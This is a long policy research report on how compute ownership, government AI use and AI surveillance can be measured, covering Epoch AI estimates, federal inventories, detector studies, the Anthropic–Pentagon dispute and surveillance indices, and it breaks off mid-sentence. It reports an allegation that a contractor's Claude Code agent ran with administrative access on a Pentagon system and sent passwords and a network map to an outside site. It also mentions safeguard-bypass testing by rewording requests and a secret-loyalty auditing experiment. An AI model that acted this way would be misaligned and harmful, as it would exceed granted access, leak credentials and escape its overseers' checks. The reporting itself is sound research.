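Epoch AI relies on what companies disclose or leak to estimate rented compute. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that OpenAI disclosed a total power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts into 1.74 million H100e. As a check, Epoch also estimates the total from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending that year and gets 1.64 million. For 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

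Anthropic has made no such disclosure. Epoch's main evidence is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI has an interest in how its investors see a competitor. Reported spending points to a lower figure, since Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud services in 2025. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have grown late in the year or that its chips were cheaper to rent, and it widens its range to allow for errors. Epoch also cites the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, which held at least 470,000 H100e, as support for a total of over a million.

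Even company accounts that mention specific customers don't help much. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that contributed meaningful revenue by renting chips from Nvidia's customers. Epoch infers that this is OpenAI because OpenAI describes itself in those words. The cloud companies could check this against their billing records, but they have little reason to publish them.

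It is also unclear what counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch estimates that including or excluding this compute could change a developer's total by 10% to 25%. Whether a monitor should include it would depend on what the monitor is measuring. OpenAI can't move Microsoft's chips to its own research, so they don't help it build a better model, but they do let more people use its models.

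### What evaluators could add

An institute's experience running models would help it estimate what a given number of chips can do, which is a separate question from who owns them. H100-equivalents (H100e) are based on peak speed, and Epoch AI considers them most accurate for training. When a model serves thousands of agents at once, the chips' memory and the connections between them also matter.

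Epoch has built a second index that estimates how many agents' requests a chip can handle at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, the world's total capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of peak speed but about 73% of capacity for agents. Owners whose chips are mostly Blackwells would therefore have a larger share of the world's compute on the second index than by peak speed, and owners of older chips a smaller one.

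The second index is also calculated from the chips' specifications. When Epoch tested it on a real model, Kimi K3, a Blackwell chip of the newest kind did only about half the calculated work. AISI could run this sort of test on many models, because it already records the tokens and time each task takes. It could run open-weight models on the public compute to which it has priority access.

Such measurements would help a government estimate what a set of chips can do. Suppose tests show that 1,000 chips process 20 billion tokens an hour with a certain model. A full attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, uses up to 100 million tokens, so the chips could run 200 attempts an hour. If the model succeeds in six attempts out of ten, they could complete 120 attacks an hour. If the real speed were half the calculated speed, as with Kimi K3, the number would be 60. A government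 would learn much more from this estimate about what the owner or tenant of those chips could do than from a figure in H100e.

AI safety institutes usually test closed models by sending requests to the developer's servers. They can see the price and the response time, but they would have to ask the developer how many chips processed the requests. They also lack cloud contracts, customer records and lists of which chips went to which buyer, and would probably need a law that requires companies to report them.

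### Tracking individual chips

Sellers' accounts record how many chips left the factory, but often not where they went after the first sale. This matters because some chips appear to have been smuggled. Epoch AI cites a 2026 American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker SuperMicro of sending at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, and possibly as much as $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered.

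A register of serial numbers would make that kind of discrepancy easy to find. Buyers and sellers would record the chips that changed hands, and an inspector could compare the list with the machines in the building. The register would also settle most arguments about ownership, because Epoch would no longer have to infer Meta's share from its capital spending. A dishonest owner could still report chips as present after selling them, so the inspector would have to visit or check remotely.

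Location verification is meant to provide the check from a distance. In one common design, a trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply after t seconds means that the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Real networks are slower, so the true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, and several servers in different places can narrow it further. The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, and a chip that stops answering may be in another country or may just be switched off.

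Technologies for checking what others do with AI were still at an early stage in 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues listed verification among seven areas for American policy and called for faster development, so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements about AI. An institute with hardware specialists could test whether a location check resists tampering, which is similar to AISI's existing work on safeguards.

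Location checks would help a monitor work out how much compute each government can reach through its territory, but they would not show who rents it. Some Chinese companies reportedly rent advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which American export controls still allowed in early 2026. Those chips could all pass a location check while being used by a customer in China.

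## How is government use of AI tracked, and what do the records miss?

Governments can hide their use of AI behind secrecy laws that companies don't have, but some also publish registers of it. In the United States, an executive order of December 2020 told federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and the Advancing American AI Act later made this a statutory requirement. Agencies must share these lists with one another and with the public, according to the federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

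### The American inventory

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, combines the agencies' lists of AI uses into one inventory. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024.

The government's use of AI didn't necessarily double in a year. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) puts the 2024 inventory at more than 2,000 entries, presumably because agencies added some after the first count. By that figure, the inventory grew by about 80% at most. Better reporting also raises the numbers. The Department of Justice's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2024 has 241 entries, a 1,507% increase from 15 in 2023. The department's use of AI is unlikely to have grown sixteenfold in that time.

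A single agency can also skew the inventory. FedScoop found that NASA reported so many new uses for 2025 that science became the most common category. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of entries, and the categories had changed since 2024, so it is hard to tell which kinds of use are growing fastest.

The reporting rules leave out much of what someone monitoring political power would want to see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Other agencies only have to certify on a form that they use commercial off-the-shelf products, not list each one, so an office whose staff use a commercial chatbot all day may add nothing to the count of 3,611. Agencies must still list each "high-impact" use individually,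 even if it relies on a commercial product.

The inventory is also slow to appear. Under internal guidance obtained by FedScoop, agencies had to submit their 2025 lists by 4 November and publish them by 2 December, but the first deadline fell during a government shutdown. OMB did not release the combined inventory until April 2026. If an agency starts using a system in January, the public may not find out for more than a year.

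### How complete are the entries?

In 2023, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checked 23 civilian agencies' lists of their AI uses. It recommended that 15 of them add missing information and make their data follow the official guidance. In all, it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including the Office of Management and Budget. GAO left out the Department of Defense because it had recently published other reports on AI there.

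GAO compared what agencies had reported with what the rules required. That is a good way to find blank fields and wrongly classified entries, but it is less likely to find a system that an agency never listed. To estimate how many are missing, an auditor could compare the inventory with a second list from a different source, such as the agency's contracts. If the inventory has n₁ uses, the contracts reveal n₂, and m appear in both, then the total number N is roughly

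N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose an agency lists 100 AI systems, a search of its contracts finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The search found a fifth of the listed systems. If it also found a fifth of the unlisted ones, the agency has about 250 systems, and about 120 of them appear on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes a system no more or less likely to appear on the other. An agency that wants to hide a system will probably keep it off both, so the true total could be higher.

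The 2024 inventory made this kind of comparison easier. It links uses to particular contracts and solicitations, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. But agencies developed about half of the uses in-house, and a search of contracts would miss many of those.

The entries for high-impact uses come closest to describing power. An agency must test such a system, assess its effects on people's rights, have someone independent review it, monitor it, and offer an appeal to anyone it decides against. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that reorganises the official data, counts 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. It reports that about seven in ten agencies have given no information on each of these safeguards. These shares should be treated with some caution because the site counts 41 reporting agencies, while GovExec counts 56. A blank field also doesn't prove that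 a safeguard is missing. Still, most agencies have not stated whether people can appeal, which is one of the few facts in the inventory about who can overrule a system.

### The British and European registers

Britain publishes a separate record for each algorithmic tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must complete one if a tool has a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, or deals with people directly. The record describes who is responsible for the tool, who supplied it, what data it uses, how staff use its output and how people can appeal. A monitor could learn more about control from one of these records than from most American entries. But a department decides for itself whether a tool's influence is "significant", and it can withhold details for reasons such as national security.

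The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems. Once the Act's rules for these systems take effect, companies will have to register them before selling them, and public authorities will have to register their use of them. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

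The closed section is better for a monitor than the American exemption, because someone outside the police force will have a record of the system. An institute with access could publish totals by country and type of system without revealing how any police force works, though the public would still depend on officials to report honestly about other officials.

### Use that no one registers

Some AI use may go unregistered because the agency does not know about it. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026) relays a WIRED investigation published on 29 October. A contractor for the consulting firm Accenture allegedly connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The agent reportedly ran there for about two months with administrative access, and it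 appears to have sent passwords and a map of the Pentagon's unclassified network to an outside website. Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the status of the systems.

A register of government AI use depends on someone deciding to fill in a form. Atkinson and O'Bryan instead looked for signs of AI use in the writing style of documents that governments publish anyway. They introduce the approach with the example of the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1954 worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium as its fuel.

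### The document pilot

Atkinson and O'Bryan collected 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American sources, taking at most 100 from each source per year. They used 2021 as a baseline because language models were not yet in wide use, and compared it with 2024, 2025 and 2026 up to 25 April.

They ran every document through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram splits a document into passages, classifies each one, and returns the share of the text that it attributes to AI, from 0 to 1. A source's score is the average of its documents' scores, and a country's score is the average of its sources' scores.

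In 2021 the scores were close to zero everywhere. By 2026 the average was 0.07 for the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12) and 0.05 for the American ones (0.01 to 0.11). The intervals overlap heavily, so the study provides no good evidence that either government uses AI more.

| Source | Documents in 2026 | Score in 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper (commentary) | 100 | 0.14 | 0.09–0.21 |
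| Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator | 100 | 0.13 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Chinese science ministry (work briefings) | 42 | 0.11 | 0.02–0.21 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 0.10 | 0.04–0.17 |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.20 |
| Chinese State Council documents | 19 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Official commentary on Chinese policies | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
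| US Federal Register, the government's official journal | 86 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Chinese ministry documents | 65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| White House science office news | 5 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 |

Only the top four sources have intervals that exclude zero. DARPA's score of 0.08 comes from 13 documents, so one document written entirely by AI would be enough to produce it.

The zero for the White House science office is even weaker evidence, because it rests on only five documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws documents at random from the sample. All five documents scored zero, so every redraw gives zero and the interval has no width. But if AI had helped to write 45% of the office's documents, and Pangram caught all of them, there would still be about a 5% chance that a sample of five included none of them. The data therefore can't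 rule out that the office uses AI to help write nearly half of what it publishes.

### What the score measures

A score of 0.13 means that Pangram attributed, on average, 13% of a document's text to AI. That average could come from 13 documents in 100 being entirely AI-written, which would suggest that a few people have AI write whole documents, or from every document containing a few AI-written sentences. Atkinson and O'Bryan print examples that score 1.00, so Pangram attributed at least some documents entirely to AI.

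The detector also makes two kinds of error, and they pull the score in opposite directions. Let π be the share of text that AI really wrote, s the share of AI text that the detector catches, and f the share of human text that it wrongly flags. The observed score p is then

p = s × π + f × (1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

People must have written almost all the text from 2021, so that year's score gives an estimate of f, the detector's false positive rate. For the Chinese internet regulator, f was about 0.01. If the detector catches 95% of AI text, the regulator's score of 0.13 implies that AI wrote about 13% of its text. If the detector catches only half, the share is about 24%.

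The baseline doesn't measure s. Independent evaluations found Pangram the strongest commercial detector, even on text paraphrased to disguise it. But the evidence that it works well in Chinese comes mostly from Pangram itself, which also helped fund the pilot. The false-alarm rate may also have changed since 2021, for example if people who read a lot of AI text have started to write like it. Some detectors are more likely to flag people writing in a second language.

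Evaluators know how to solve this problem. An institute could take 300 official Chinese documents from 2021, have several models write new versions from the same facts, and count how many Pangram detects. If it detected 80%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The institute could repeat the test after people had edited the drafts, as officials usually would, and then try detectors from other companies. AISI already does similar work when it rewords a forbidden request many times to see which versions get past a safeguard.

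Atkinson and O'Bryan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspect 200 of their documents for problems. The model flagged two DARPA documents from 2026 as suspicious because it treated the "U.S. Department of War" they mentioned as nonexistent. Seven documents had no real content, often because the web page was only a link to a PDF. A wider search found 29 such pages, and the researchers recovered the text of all but one, which the Chinese science ministry had removed from its website. The ministry's site keeps nothing from before late 2023, so the researchers had to rely on the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. Anyone who tracks governments through official websites will need to save copies early.

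### From writing to decisions

Even a perfect detector would show only how someone drafted a document. A tax office that let a model choose whom to audit would score zero if its staff wrote every letter themselves. A ministry could score close to 1 if its press office used a chatbot for announcements, even though the minister made every decision personally.

*Military Review*, one of the sources with high scores, publishes essays by officers and defence researchers, with a note that the views are their own. One of its essays, about sergeants in a mountain division, scored 0.94. Someone probably used AI to write it, but that is little evidence of how the Army plans operations.

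Atkinson and O'Bryan offer weak evidence for their suggestion that AI writing appears closer to policymaking in China than in the United States. They base it on two of the highest Chinese scores, which belong to the internet regulator and the science ministry. But the State Council and ministry documents, the Chinese texts closest to actual policy, score about zero, and the highest score in the study belongs to a newspaper. The regulator's score pools eleven sections of its website, including news and commentary as well as rules, and the AI-written example the paper prints is an essay praising a new policy.

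They propose running the test every month on a fixed set of sources, with selection rules published in advance, and treating a rise in the results as a reason to look at procurement records or interview officials. They warn that the method could lead to false accusations, encourage governments to disguise their use of AI, or feed a race if people took a rise as proof that a rival was speeding up.

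A detector that could identify which model wrote a text would be more useful for measuring power. If a ministry's documents all came from one company's model, or from a foreign one, that would be evidence of dependence on a supplier. Procurement records can already provide some of this information. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite a collection of Chinese army notices from the second half of 2025 that specify tools built on DeepSeek's models. Those notices identify the model more reliably than writing style can, but they don't show whether anyone used the tools after buying them.

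### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over contract terms revealed an unusual amount about military use of AI. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists what neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

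In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

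Anthropic refused, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet one of the laws' definition of a supply chain risk. The court also granted a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

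But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the dissenting judge thought this law required a bad motive and the majority did not. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

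On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government asked the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

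Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude within weeks.

### What the dispute revealed

None of this would have appeared in the federal inventory, because the Department of Defense is exempt from it. The terms became public because the negotiations failed and Anthropic sued. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A replacement vendor that accepts the "any lawful use" clause has no reason to go to court, so the public may never see its contract.

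The case does provide several of the facts needed for Kim and colleagues' index. It shows the means the department used (threats and a blacklist), what Anthropic lost by refusing, and how quickly the department could switch to other suppliers. It also shows that one court could overrule the president and the defence secretary on one designation, while another court let the other designation stand. A monitor of political concentration would want to record both outcomes.

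The appeals court accepted the department's fear that Claude might refuse to work during a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The best documented of these, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. An institute could have measured how often Claude Gov refuses lawful military requests and compared that rate with the rates for competitors' models. This would resemble AISI's tests of compliance with criminal requests, except that a refusal would count as the failure.

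But the department also worried about what Anthropic might do to later versions of the model. Testing each new version before installing it would catch an obvious change, though auditors in the secret-loyalty experiment missed hidden ones. Testing also could not settle whether a supplier should be able to forbid a government to use its product in a particular way, or whether the department's lawyers would interpret "lawful" the same way as Anthropic's.

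The hardest fact to obtain is what the department did with Claude. The California court found that Anthropic could not directly see this and could not enforce its restrictions by technical means. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the system that produced them could not block anything. If the department gave an institute access to those records, the institute's staff could check how often the scores were right and estimate how many prompts concerned surveillance of Americans. They would still need the department's orders and legal advice to find out who had asked for the surveillance and whether anyone in the chain of command could have refused.

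## How is the spread of AI surveillance measured?

Claude Gov's risk scores cover one system in one department. To measure how widely governments use AI to watch people, researchers have to count systems across whole countries. Most of those systems do simpler jobs than Claude, such as matching faces to photographs or reading number plates.

NIST, the agency that houses the American centre, already runs large public tests of one such technology, face recognition. It ranks developers' software by error rate but doesn't record who uses the software.

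### How NIST tests face recognition

In NIST's one-to-many test, the software compares a photo of an unknown person with a gallery of known people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, which covers algorithms submitted in November 2018, reports that most were prototypes from the research laboratories of commercial suppliers. NIST received compiled programs that it could run but not inspect. It ran them on the same photos and listed the results by developer name. The main test set had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, according to Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. Smaller sets contained harder images, including 200,000 side views.

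The software can miss someone who is in the gallery or return a match for someone who isn't. It gives each possible match a score, and the user sets the minimum score that counts. Raising this minimum reduces false matches but increases misses.

The choice of threshold depends on how the police work. In slides for a talk, Grother contrasts "lights out" identification, where the system decides by itself, with investigation, where a person reviews a list of candidates. The top two candidates in his example score 3.142 and 2.998, so an officer who reviews up to eight candidates sees both, but one who reviews only scores above 3.0 sees just the first. NIST can measure the errors under either policy, but it can't tell which policy a police force follows.

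The size of the gallery matters too. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, a search of N people produces on average

E = N × f

false matches. NIST also runs a one-to-one test, which checks whether two photos show the same person. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported in March 2026 that developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to it. One from the company Iris ID, which ranked 112th at best, rejected about 1.1% of genuine pairs when f was one in a million. That is good enough for a border gate, where a traveller is compared only with their own passport. But if a search of 12 million people worked like 12 million such comparisons, it would return about 12 wrong people. The police would have to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

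The rankings change often. In July 2025, QazSmartVision led five categories of the one-to-many test, as Biometric Update reported. On 13 August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in the latest round. This is the company's own account, and it shows that vendors can use good results as advertising, but not how many police forces have bought the product. A developer ranked 200th could supply a whole country while the top-ranked one has no government customers. NIST also tests prototypes, so the version that a police force bought years ago may perform worse than the one tested.

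### Counting countries

Other researchers often start from the AI Global Surveillance Index, which Steven Feldstein compiled at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) looked for documented evidence of AI surveillance in 176 countries and recorded which types he found. With one full-time researcher and some volunteers, he searched news articles, company documents, academic work and reports by campaign groups, and sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability. Blog posts and similar sources counted only if several other sources confirmed them.

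Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, repeated the exercise with a fourth type of surveillance.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart city or safe city platforms (sensor networks that feed a command centre) | 56 | 64 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing (software that directs patrols or predicts crime) | 52 | 69 |
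| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

The increase from 75 to 97 countries is not a reliable measure of growth, because the new category alone may have brought some countries into the index. The sources go back to 2012, and Feldstein warned in 2019 that it was nearly impossible to establish which systems were in use in a given year. In 2022 he described the 97 governments both as having acquired these tools and as actively using them, though a government can acquire a tool without using it. The update also leaves out automated border gates at airports and privately owned places such as malls.

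A more careful search can also be mistaken for growth in AI surveillance. A 2018 report, *Freedom on the Net*, found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of 65 countries. A year later, Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Twenty-nine governments are unlikely to have bought their first Chinese system within a year, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two projects searched.

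The index recorded AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies in 2019. But it counts only documented use, and journalists and campaigners find out more in democracies. If 60% of liberal democracies and 90% of closed autocracies really used AI surveillance, and researchers could document 85% of the cases in the democracies and 41% in the autocracies, the index would show the same figures. Feldstein left out several countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, because the evidence was only circumstantial. He also noted that some companies, such as Huawei, may want to advertise their surveillance products while others keep theirs quiet.

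The index is more informative about suppliers. In 2019 Feldstein linked Chinese companies to AI surveillance in 63 countries and American companies to 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries, while Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, supplied 14. These figures are minimums from the same uneven sources, but publicity alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 50 to 14.

### Police contracts in China

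Procurement records can show how much a government buys, and when. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected 2,997,105 contracts issued by all levels of the Chinese government between 2013 and 2019 from a finance ministry database. They matched these to a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software, and found 28,023 contracts between those companies and public security bodies, such as local police. A 2018 contract from Heilongjiang Province was for a system meant to cover at least 30 million people.

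Beraja and colleagues wanted to know whether officials buy the technology in response to unrest. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from GDELT, a database that uses software to extract events from the news, and assigned them to prefectures, the level of government below the province. Their model is

A(i, t+1) = β × U(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + controls + error

U is the amount of unrest in prefecture i in quarter t, and A is the number of face recognition contracts that the prefecture's public security bodies sign in the next quarter. The term α(t) accounts for whatever affects all of China in a quarter, and γ(i) accounts for lasting differences between prefectures. β shows whether a prefecture's public security bodies sign more contracts than usual after more unrest than usual. Its estimated value is about 0.20, with both U and A in standard deviations. About 18 extra incidents went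 with roughly 0.7 extra contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as fast economic growth, could cause both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used only the part of unrest that they could predict from local weather combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. Thunder, for example, affects whether people gather in the street but should have little effect on police budgets. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38. The method would fail if weather affected purchases other than through unrest, but weather alone did not predict purchases, which makes this less likely.

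They then tested whether the purchases work. Weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more face recognition. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect. Public security agencies that bought more of it also hired fewer police afterwards, and more of their staff worked at desks. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring power in Dahl's sense, because it estimates how much one actor's purchase changes what other people do. The hiring result also fits the concern that AI could replace the officials whose cooperation rulers need.

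The study's main analysis leaves out contracts from provincial and central government. In Xinjiang, where Chinese surveillance has been most intense, the provincial government issued almost 40% of the public security contracts. The analysis would also miss any secret purchases. The unrest data depend on news reports, and China censors its press, though Radio Free Asia's counts gave similar levels of unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability.

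### Exports

Chinese companies that won police contracts after unrest then made more software, including for commercial customers, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) examines where such exports go.

To count international sales of AI, researchers started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography and confirmed that 313 of them described such a sale. They then searched the websites and news coverage of the companies in the bibliography, and of other surveillance companies in a financial database. Software picked out possible deals, and a person checked each one. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 deals and the United States in 215. China sold to 83 of the hundred largest economies and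 the United States to 57.

The study concludes that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but this is relative to their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Strong democracies imported more surveillance AI, with an average of 18.2 deals per country compared with 8.5. After adjusting for GDP and distance, an autocracy or weak democracy was 3.8 percentage points less likely than a strong democracy to import other advanced technology from a given country, but only half a point less likely to import surveillance AI.

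China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, with a wide margin of error of about 2 to 42 points. The United States showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and their elections and media tended to become less free around the same time. That could mean the technology helps to weaken democratic institutions, or that governments already trying to weaken them also buy it.

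This database records announced deals, which may not lead to working systems. Beraja and colleagues know the contract value for only about 5% of the deals, so a national network and a small trial usually count the same.

### Local police in the United States

More detailed data exist for American police forces. The *Atlas of Surveillance*, a joint project of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Nevada, Reno, had more than 15,000 entries from over 6,000 jurisdictions in August 2026. Each entry records that a law enforcement agency has a particular technology, such as face recognition, drones, number plate readers, or devices that imitate a mobile phone mast to locate phones. Not all of these technologies use AI.

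According to EFF's *Methodology*, a volunteer receives one place and one technology to research, often because a commercial database of government purchases suggests a match. The volunteer spends 20 to 30 minutes looking for evidence in news stories, press releases and the minutes of public meetings, and then interns and EFF staff check the entry. More than 1,300 students and volunteers had taken part by February 2025. EFF says that police forces may have abandoned some of the systems without anyone reporting it, and that face recognition is particularly hard to track because local governments keep freezing or banning it.

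According to Biometric Update's *US biometric surveillance database reaches 10,000 data points*, the Atlas had 9,850 entries for 5,500 agencies in 2022, or about 1.8 per agency. It now has about 2.5 entries per jurisdiction. If agencies and jurisdictions are roughly comparable, most of the recent growth comes from police forces with several technologies, though some may also come from volunteers searching the same places again.

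The Atlas shows how much a count depends on open government. It relies on council minutes, published budgets and hundreds of freedom of information requests, and few of the countries that worry Feldstein most would release such records. A monitor could copy the method in much of Europe but not in Belarus.

### Presence and intensity

Feldstein's index records whether a country uses each surveillance technology, not how heavily. A country where one city tried out a single camera for a month gets the same "yes" for face recognition as a country with a national network. Feldstein chose this approach because there was too little information to score how heavily each country used AI surveillance, and guessing would have introduced the researchers' own bias. That was reasonable in 2019, but a yes-or-no measure saturates, as AISI's cyber tasks did. Once a country has all four technologies, its score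 can't rise even if its government expands their use.

In the table, two invented countries with 10 million adults each have the same score.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies present in the index | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Cameras with face recognition | 40, in one railway station | 400,000, in every city |
| People in the face database | 20,000 with convictions | All 10 million adults |
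| Other records linked to it | None | Phone, tax, travel and hospital records |
| Who approves a search | A judge | The officer on duty |
| Searches per year | 500 | 20 million |

Suppose Country A runs one search a year for every 20,000 adults, and Country B runs two for every adult. A monitor might learn the number of cameras, and perhaps the links between databases, from procurement records, but the number of searches would have to come from the police force's own logs. The law sets out who must approve a search, but the monitor would also need to know whether judges ever refuse.

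The Chinese contract study comes closer to measuring intensity, because it counts purchases in each place and quarter. But the Heilongjiang system for 30 million people counts as one contract, the same as a system for a single district. Weighting contracts by value would help, though prices also depend on discounts and on how much hardware is included.

Language models will make AI surveillance harder to measure. The Chinese contract data end in 2019, the export data in 2021 and Feldstein's index in 2022, and none of them has a category for software that can read millions of police reports and suggest whom to question. A police force could add such a model to a system that is already counted, and its country's score would not change. Procurement notices can reveal some of these models, as the Chinese army's notices did for tools built on DeepSeek. Counting police contracts since 2023 would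 help show how widely public security agencies have bought similar tools. But an agency can download an open-weight model without buying anything, so even a complete set of contracts could miss it.

### Checking whether the systems work

A purchased system may also do much less than its vendor promised. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) gives several examples. Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, yet crime in the surrounding province of Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years, though province-wide crime is a crude measure of how well one city's cameras work. A smart city project in Kenya had barely begun after 13 years. People Feldstein spoke to in the Philippines described the government's Chinese equipment as mostly "security theater", meant to intimidate.

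A testing institute could settle many such cases. Suppose 200 volunteers add their photos to a city's system and walk past its cameras at different times of day. If the system identifies 60 of them, its hit rate is 30%, give or take about 6 points. NIST's tests on portraits can't provide this figure, because it depends on the lighting, the camera angles and the software version the city installed. The institute could also check whether the system misidentifies some ethnic groups more often, and whether it connects to the databases listed in the contract.

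The hit rate would be more useful alongside the number of cameras. If each camera identifies a passer-by with probability h, and its misses are independent of the others', then someone who passes k cameras is identified at least once with probability

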